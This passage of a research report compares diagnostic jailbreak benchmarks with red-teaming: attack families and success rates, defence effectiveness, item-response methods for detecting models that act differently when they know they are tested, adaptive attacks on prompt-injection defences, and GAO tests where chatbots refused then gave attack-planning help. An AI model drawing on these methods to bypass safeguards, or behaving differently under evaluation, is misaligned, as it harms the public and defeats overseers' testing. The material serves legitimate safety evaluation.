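- how often prompts written for one model work on another, both as a rate and relative to the original success rate
- how concentrated the successes are on a few models
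- how much the model's activations differ between successful and failed prompts
- the cost in time and text processed

It measures the share of successful attacks that defences stop, their effect on ordinary tasks and their cost. It also measures judges' agreement with human labels, their consistency and their cost.

The researchers ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025, using 200 requests from HarmBench. They grouped the attacks by their main mechanism:

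| Mechanism | Attack and average success rate |
|---|---|
| Using the model's output probabilities to improve a prompt | LLM-Adaptive 57.7% |
| Rearranging or altering the text | Flip 41.5%, BON 18.1% |
| Having another model write and refine prompts | PAIR 50.2%, AutoDAN-Turbo 40.2% |
| Strategies designed by people | ReNeLLM 66.6%, CodeAttacker 54.6%, PAP 48.6%, DrAttack 25.6% |
| Several turns of conversation | ActorBreaker 61.4% |
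| Weaknesses with languages or ciphers | Multijail 29.7%, CipherChat 27.4% |
| Variations on fixed templates | GPTFuzzer 52.2% |

PAP, the persuasion method of Zeng and colleagues, is the closest of the 13 methods to social manipulation. Its success rate ranged from 10% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 75% on Qwen2.5 7B. PAP prompts written for one model succeeded about 36% of the time on three other models, or 0.9 times their original rate. Those three were fairly small open models, so this doesn't show that the prompts would carry over to a flagship model.

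Two of the models had almost the same average success rate but different weaknesses:

| Attack | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 79.5% | 27.0% |
| PAP | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| PAIR | 14.0% | 54.5% |
| GPTFuzzer | 1.0% | 64.0% |
| Average of all 13 | 23.2% | 23.6% |

Some of Security Cube's other measures are less informative than these success rates. The concentration index takes each model's share of an attack's total success, squares the shares and adds them up. If $\alpha_i$ is the success rate on model $i$, the index is

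$$\sum_i\left(\frac{\alpha_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j}\right)^2.$$

With ten models, the index is 0.10 if the attack works equally well on all of them and 1 if it works on only one. The index does not distinguish LLM-Adaptive from BON, which both score 0.16. LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% on the other four, while BON did not exceed 42.5% on any model.

The stability measure has a similar weakness. *SoK* defines it as the variation in success rates between requests, but the published values appear to measure how much results varied when the same request was repeated. If so, an attack that always fails on a request gets the same perfect score of 0 as one that always succeeds.

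The defence tests come closer to identifying causes because the researchers ran the same attacks on the same models with and without each defence. The five defences were a safety reminder in the system prompt, the classifier Llama Guard, a classifier that uses the model's activations, a second model that rewrites answers, and circuit breakers. If the success rate falls from $\alpha$ to $\alpha_d$, the defence has stopped $(\alpha-\alpha_d)/\alpha$ of the successful attacks.

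| Defence | Persuasion, Mistral 7B | Persuasion, Llama 3 8B | Multi-turn, Mistral 7B | Multi-turn, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reminder (SelfReminder) | 1.3% | 93.6% | 15.2% | 62.2% |
| Llama Guard | 33.4% | 35.9% | 21.2% | 51.6% |
| Activation classifier (Hidden State Guard) | 100% | 100% | 31.8% | 45.5% |
| Rewriting answers (Aligner) | 1.7% | 33.3% | 64.9% | 1.6% |
| Circuit breakers | 67.6% | 96.2% | 62.9% | 24.3% |

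The safety reminder stopped nearly all the successful persuasion attacks (PAP) on Llama but almost none on Mistral, so a developer can't assume that a remedy that works on one model will work on another. The activation classifier stopped at least 96% of successful attempts for 11 of the 13 attacks on both models, but it missed more than half of the successful attempts for the multi-turn attack, ActorBreaker.

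The researchers also report that the classifier hardly affected ordinary performance, but they tested this with tasks such as logic, arithmetic and calculus, which no sensible filter would block. These tasks don't test over-refusal, so the perfect score on persuasion might mean that the classifier also blocks people with good reasons to ask.

Security Cube's attack categories have the same limitation as the checkpoints. *SoK* sorts attacks that fit several categories by their "dominant mechanism". PAP rewords requests as well as adding persuasion, and the framework doesn't pair it with neutral rewrites. The results can show that a model is vulnerable to PAP, but not whether flattery, authority or the rewording caused the failures.

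The best-performing judge was a system in which three AI agents vote on each answer. The attack success rate it measured differed from the rate based on human labels by 0.34 percentage points. Llama Guard's differed by 8.33 points, but it processed about one eighteenth as much text. A tester with thousands of conversations might use Llama Guard on all of them and the three-agent system on a sample.

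### What item response theory can add

Item response theory, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used to study what safety benchmarks measure, can also help testers choose requests and check individual models. In its usual form, the chance that model $m$ responds safely to item $j$ is

$$P_{mj} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's safety ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73% for an item with $a_j=1$ and 88% for one with $a_j=2$.

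Because the items differ, two models with similar pass rates can have quite different abilities. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to six benchmarks. On one of them, Anthropic Red Team, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. The estimates for the best models warrant caution, because a model that passes 99.9% of the benchmark's 1,000 items has failed only one.

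The formula can also make tests much shorter. On AIR-Bench 2024, a program that chose each item based on the model's previous answers needed only six of the 5,694 items to produce a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the full one. But on HarmBench, randomly chosen items did about as well, and on SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 fastest.

A short test that ranks models well may still miss a weakness to one tactic. Neither study breaks its results down by social tactic or uses matched controls for social cues. A tester could add both by extending the formula:

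$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a_j(\theta_m-b_j) - c\,\delta_{mt}.$$

Here $c$ is 1 when the message contains the cue and 0 for its control, and $\delta_{mt}$ is how much tactic $t$ weakens model $m$. These values for one model would form a vulnerability profile that accounts for the difficulty of each request. They would identify a cue's effect only as well as the controls isolate it, because a statistical model can't correct for a badly matched pair.

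The difficulty of each item would also need updating. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and sharpness apply only to the group of models tested.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used the same approach to detect models that behave differently when tested. A model that passes difficult items but fails easy ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its overall score looks normal. To create such cases, the researchers told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either on every item or only on some.

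When set to flag 10% of normal models, the alarm caught 80% to 100% of the cases with selective caution, depending on the instructions. It caught only 35% of the cases with caution on every item, because these models looked like normal but stricter ones. When the researchers also compared each model's ability with an earlier estimate, they detected 94% to 97% of all cases. A model trained to hide the difference might be harder to catch.

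They also found that a model's answers to 500 selected items can identify it. By comparing answers with earlier records, they correctly identified 13 of 14 models offered through online services. Testers running a long diagnostic test could repeat this comparison to check whether the provider has changed the model partway through.

### Training against a fixed list

Developers can train a model on any list of tactics and wordings that testers publish. The model may then pass the test without becoming much harder to manipulate in other ways.

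*SoK* reports an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on HarmBench, then attacked them with HarmBench requests and with new requests chosen to overlap with HarmBench as little as possible. The average attack success rate fell by 27.9 points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on the new requests, which suggests that nearly all the improvement carried over.

However, the published results probably contain a copying error. For all 13 attacks, the trained Qwen model's rates on the new requests are identical to the trained Mistral model's rates on HarmBench. In the other columns, rates fell by about 20 points for Qwen on HarmBench and 18 for Mistral on the new requests. This still suggests that the training helped with unfamiliar requests, but the evidence is weaker because the two figures come from different models.

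The experiment also used the same 13 attack methods before and after training, so it can't show whether a model trained to resist one set of tactics would resist another.

Testers can reduce the problem by publishing the definitions and keeping some of the wordings private. If a developer's new model shows a lift of 2 points for claimed authority on the public wordings but 12 points on equally difficult private ones, the developer has mostly taught the model to recognise the published messages. If both lifts are close to 2 points, the model has probably become more resistant to claims of authority, at least of the kinds the testers thought to write.

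## Red-teaming, and how it compares with diagnostic tests

A diagnostic test can cover only the tactics its designers thought of. Red-teaming can find others, but it is a poor way to estimate how often they work or to determine why.

### Experts

Developers often hire experienced testers to attack a model before its release. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such testers find that automated attacks miss. The researchers work at Scale AI, which red-teams models commercially, and most of their testers had already attacked at least three leading models before those models were released.

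The testers used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench to attack versions of Llama 3 8B that had extra defences. They saw only a chat window and had up to 30 minutes for each request. Up to three testers tried each request independently, and a success counted only if a human reviewer and a language model both confirmed it. Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks on three of the defences. In the last column, a request counts as a success if any of the six attacks worked.

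| Defence | Experts | Best single automated attack | Any of six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers (RR) | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Latent adversarial training (LAT) | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Training on the model's answers (DERTA) | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

A developer who relied on the automated attacks would have thought the first two defences were nearly secure. Those attacks were also a poor guide to which defence was stronger. A fourth defence, CYGNET, had resisted every automated attack in its developers' own tests, but the experts broke it more often than they broke circuit breakers (70.4% against 51.7%).

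Human ingenuity may explain only part of the gap, because the experts could hold a conversation while the programs sent single messages. When Bullwinkel and colleagues later tried an automated multi-turn attack against circuit breakers, it succeeded 54.2% of the time, about as often as the experts. The requests and judges differed, but the similar rates suggest that much of the experts' advantage came from having several turns.

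Li and colleagues advise caution in comparing attacks by people with attacks by programs. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reproduces comments from a reviewer of their study, who objected that the two kinds of attack had different time limits and budgets. The reviewer also asked how other researchers could compare their defences with those in the study if the testers' skill varied.

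The testers' knowledge of the subject matters too. In a second experiment, they attempted to recover biosecurity knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model. They had no technical training in the field and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues removed the time limit and stopped the experiment after 240 total hours of work. The testers succeeded on 51.2% of 43 questions, twice the rate for the six automated attacks combined. Li and colleagues suspect that people with a background in biology would have done better, so this result may underestimate what a knowledgeable attacker could recover.

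Expert testing takes a lot of time. With three people spending 30 minutes on each of 240 requests, testing one defence could take up to 360 hours, plus time for review. Successful attacks were fairly quick, however, averaging between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes depending on the defence. These times were also a poor measure of how strong a defence was. Successful attacks on circuit breakers took an average of 13.9 minutes, less than those on LAT, even though LAT failed far more often.

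The experts also produced 537 successful conversations, labelled each with its main tactic, and explained their approach. A developer can learn from these which tactics to investigate, but can't tell from them how often a tactic works, because the conversations in which it failed are left out.

### Public contests and programs

A public contest recruits a crowd instead of a few experts, often by offering prizes. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, ran one online with more than 500 participants. Two of the defences they tested are meant to protect agents against planted instructions. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

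These counts don't show that Spotlighting is the weaker defence, because more people may have attacked it, or they may have spent longer on it. Contests are valuable because they attract a variety of people, including some a company would never have thought to hire. But organisers have less control over what participants try, and a prize for the most successes may encourage participants to repeat one trick with small changes.

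Programs can make far more attempts than people. Most repeatedly propose attacks, score the model's answers, and use the most promising attacks to write the next batch. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes automated red-teaming that also adjusts its strategy after each answer. Nasr and colleagues used three kinds of program. The first calculates which changes to the text would make a harmful answer more likely, the second trains a language model by rewarding it for successful attacks, and the third has a language model vary the best attacks so far.

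Nasr and colleagues describe a standard attack method that takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to produce one short piece of text. Yet they report that skilled people still routinely do better than programs at attacking language models. In earlier research on image classifiers, simple programs found errors far more effectively than people could.

### Why passing a fixed test proves little

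Researchers often test a new defence on a collection of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that this makes weak defences look strong. They attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each one. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

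Against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while a program that adapted its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. A third defence, RPO, adds to the prompt a protective text that its developers optimised against known jailbreaks. Two adaptive programs succeeded against it on 96% and 98% of HarmBench requests. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these prompt-based defences and the kinds that worked without them.

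A low score on fixed attacks therefore shows little more than that those attacks no longer work. Similarly, if a model has learned to resist one set of flattering messages, that shows little about whether it would resist others. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge are unlikely to explain their result.

Their rates don't measure how often an ordinary user would succeed, because the programs could try repeatedly and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. They also tested each defence on its own, whereas commercial products combine several, and some defences protect against planted instructions rather than jailbreaks.

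Nasr and colleagues conclude that a defence can't be considered robust if any adaptive attack defeats it. This is the right standard when one success could be catastrophic. For less serious harms, a defence that stops casual users and slows down determined ones can still be worth having. Its developer should report how much time or money it takes to defeat the defence, because a near-zero success rate on old attacks doesn't measure this.

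### The GAO tests of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress, red-teamed Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini without telling the companies that make them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), released on 18 November 2026, reports that all four chatbots gave information that could help someone plan an attack, each in less than 12 hours.

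The investigators used two scenarios, a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the power grid intended to damage the economy. They randomly assigned two chatbots to each, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). They used the consumer versions available at the time, which Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. These tests covered the products as customers used them, whereas OpenAI switches off the production filters for its own jailbreak tests.

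The safeguards did respond, and Homeland Security Newswire reports that all four chatbots refused at first. GAO's own summary is less specific, mentioning refusals, removed information and suspended accounts. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* quotes the report as finding that both chatbots in the bombing scenario initially refused but later complied. The other safeguards were no more effective. According to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026), one company suspended an investigator's account only after testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories, but GAO couldn't tell whether these were safety measures or errors.

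GAO checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. It judged the plans largely viable, although some answers contained mistakes such as inaccurate maps. The investigators had assembled the plans themselves from the chatbots' answers, outside sources and their own experience, and for safety they did not test every instruction. The tests therefore show that the chatbots gave useful help, but not that a user could have carried out an attack by following their answers alone.

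GAO withheld its prompts but listed the kinds of technique it used, according to Homeland Security Newswire: role-play, encodings such as ciphers, harmful requests disguised as legitimate ones, and gradual escalation. The last two can count as social manipulation, but without the prompts it is hard to tell how much of GAO's success came from them. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester could obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, as CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports.

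### The limits of the GAO results

GAO agreed with Anthropic that its own tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between products. Even if the four tests had been a random sample of such attempts, a true success rate of 47% would produce four successes out of four about 5% of the time. Each chatbot faced one test, and a chatbot that complied in the grid scenario might have refused in the bombing scenario, so the results don't show which product is safest.

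Anthropic also objected that GAO had no comparison group without a chatbot, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Comparing results with such a group's would show uplift, or how much more a user can achieve with the tool than without it. CBS News quotes GAO as saying that the details were "not novel" and many were available online, but that the chatbots had completed in hours what could have taken weeks or months. That time saving is an estimate. GAO could have measured it by giving a second group of investigators the same task and an ordinary search engine. It accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work.

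OpenAI asked GAO to separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added, and pointed out that ChatGPT had refused many requests or given safer answers. The company reviewed 325 responses, according to IBTimes UK, and FedScoop reports that it judged three of them (0.9%) to fall short of its policies. GAO instead counted the whole exercise as a single test, which ChatGPT failed.

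Both counts can be correct, because OpenAI counted individual responses while GAO asked whether an investigator would eventually get the information they wanted. Someone who can keep trying may need only a few bad answers. Some of the useful information may also have been in answers that were acceptable on their own, which a count of policy violations would miss. Kevin Walsh of GAO described a similar count by a company he did not name. Of more than 300 prompts, the company found that about a third got harmless answers, a third were refused, and a third got answers that steered towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that the investigators had got the information anyway.

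OpenAI also sent its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced the 325 responses. Astra generally refused more often and gave safer alternatives, and it refused the prompts that had led to the three responses OpenAI considered failures. GAO's report includes no outside verification of these results. Even if they are accurate, the replay was a fixed test of the kind that Nasr and colleagues criticise. The investigators wrote their messages in response to an older model's answers, and they would have written different ones in response to Astra's. The replay is evidence that OpenAI blocked the routes GAO found, but it does not show that Astra would withstand another 12 hours of attack.

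The other companies also said their products had improved since the tests. Google noted that GAO had tested earlier models. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it had improved every layer of its technology. It also said it adjusts moderation to the risk of the account, and considers the paid American accounts GAO used less risky than free or foreign ones. If so, the result for Grok may not apply to other accounts. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. GAO had good reason not to publish the prompts, but without them outside researchers can't repeat the tests or find out what caused the failures.

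### Comparing the two methods

The study by Li and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, but it compares experts with automated attacks and has no matched controls. It can't show whether a diagnostic test would have found the same weaknesses in the same models. Much of the comparison below therefore rests on reasoning, and the last column shows where.

| Criterion | Red-teaming | Diagnostic test | Basis |
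|---|---|---|---|
| Finding unknown failures | Good, if the attackers are skilled and varied | Poor, because it tests a list | Evidence from Li and colleagues for experts; reasoning for diagnostic tests |
| Estimating failure rates | Poor, unless many attackers work under the same rules | Good for the tactics and requests tested | Reasoning; GAO accepts that it ran too few trials |
| Identifying causes | Suggests possible causes | Good, if the controls match | Reasoning |
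| Realism | High when attackers use the finished product | Lower, because the messages are scripted | Reasoning |
| Adapting to the model | High | Usually none | Evidence from Nasr and colleagues that adapting matters |
| Repeatability | Low with people, higher with programs | High if testers record the settings | Reasoning; Li and colleagues note that testers' skill may vary |
| Cost | Many hours of skilled work, or many automated queries | Thousands of conversations, mostly automated | Evidence from both kinds of study |
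| Risk that developers train against it | High once the attacks are public, lower with new attackers | High for public wordings, lower for private ones | Reasoning, supported by Nasr and colleagues |

Red-teaming is particularly weak at identifying causes because testers choose which tactics to use. Suppose that a red team claims authority in 300 conversations and succeeds in 30, but uses flattery in only 20 and succeeds in five. Counting only successes would make authority look six times as effective, although flattery worked 25% of the time and authority only 10%. Recording failures too would correct that mistake, but the testers might still have saved flattery for requests that already seemed likely to succeed. A diagnostic test avoids this problem by assigning tactics to requests in advance.

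Red-teaming can estimate the share of attackers who would succeed within a given time, which a scripted test can't. But this requires many attackers, since 100 messages from one person mostly reflect that person's skill. If 20 people each spend up to 12 hours attacking a chatbot and 15 succeed, the estimated success rate is 75%, with a 95% interval from about 51% to 91%. That imprecise estimate would take up to 240 hours of work.

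The features that make diagnostic tests easy to repeat also make them easier to prepare for. Maple and colleagues describe every step of their benchmark, from sending the prompts to grading the answers, so that later results can be compared with theirs, but they have to keep the attacks secret. Human red-teaming is harder to prepare for but also harder to repeat. If a red team publishes its conversations, others can repeat the exact messages, but those messages then become another fixed test.

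Automated red-teaming offers a compromise, since testers can run the same program with the same budget on two models and let it adapt to each. They could also use it to study causes by forbidding the program one tactic at a time. If its success rate falls sharply when it can't claim authority, the model is probably vulnerable to such claims. If the rate hardly changes, the program may have switched to another tactic that works. This test therefore measures how much an attacker depends on a tactic, while a matched control measures the effect of the tactic by itself.

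### A plan for testing one model

The two methods work best one after the other. Suppose the museum wants to know how well one version of its chatbot keeps the quiz answer secret. (The numbers here are invented.) It starts with ten red-teamers, some of them staff who know how visitors talk and others outsiders with experience of jailbreaks. Each spends two hours with the chatbot as visitors would see it, filters included, and saves every conversation, including failed attempts.

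They hold 200 conversations and get the answer in 14. In eight of these, the attacker claims to be a teacher preparing a class visit. In four, the attacker tells a story about a disappointed child, and the other two have no obvious tactic. The museum now has 14 examples showing that this version sometimes reveals the answer, but it can't conclude that 7% of visitors would succeed or that either story caused the failures.

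To find out, the staff write several new versions of both stories, each with a matched control, and run 400 conversations for each condition:

| Tactic | Answer revealed, control → cue | Lift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be a teacher | 10% → 26% | 16 points (11 to 21) |
| Disappointed child | 11% → 12% | 1 point (−3 to 5) |

These results suggest that, on messages like these, saying you are a teacher makes the chatbot more likely to reveal the answer. The story about the child probably makes little difference. The controls also show that the chatbot gives the answer to about one in ten visitors who use neither tactic. The red team missed this problem because its members rarely asked without a story.

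The simplest repair is to remove the answer from the chatbot's instructions. Suppose the museum can't do this, just as a developer can't easily remove knowledge of chemistry from a language model. It adds a filter that blocks any reply containing the answer, then repeats the diagnostic test with wordings that the staff did not use when they built the filter. The failure rate falls from 26% to 3% for supposed teachers and from 10% to 2% for the controls. Teachers who ask for a worksheet still get one 96% of the time, compared with 97% before. The museum can claim that the filter prevents most of these failures with little effect on teachers' requests for worksheets, but only for the kinds of message it tested.

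Next, ten new people attack the repaired chatbot for two hours each. The museum tells them how the filter works, because a determined attacker might discover this anyway. They get the answer in five of 200 conversations, each time through hints that do not contain the answer. This suggests that the filter has a specific gap, which the staff can now measure and repair in the same way.

The fall from 14 successes to five does not show how much safer the chatbot has become, since the second group may have been less skilled or approached the task differently. To measure the improvement, the museum would need the same people to attack both versions, in random order and without knowing which is which.

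If a later group of ten new attackers finds nothing, the museum can claim that ten people who knew its defences each failed to get the answer in two hours. That is useful evidence, but if one in four such attackers could succeed, a group of ten would still find nothing about 6% of the time.
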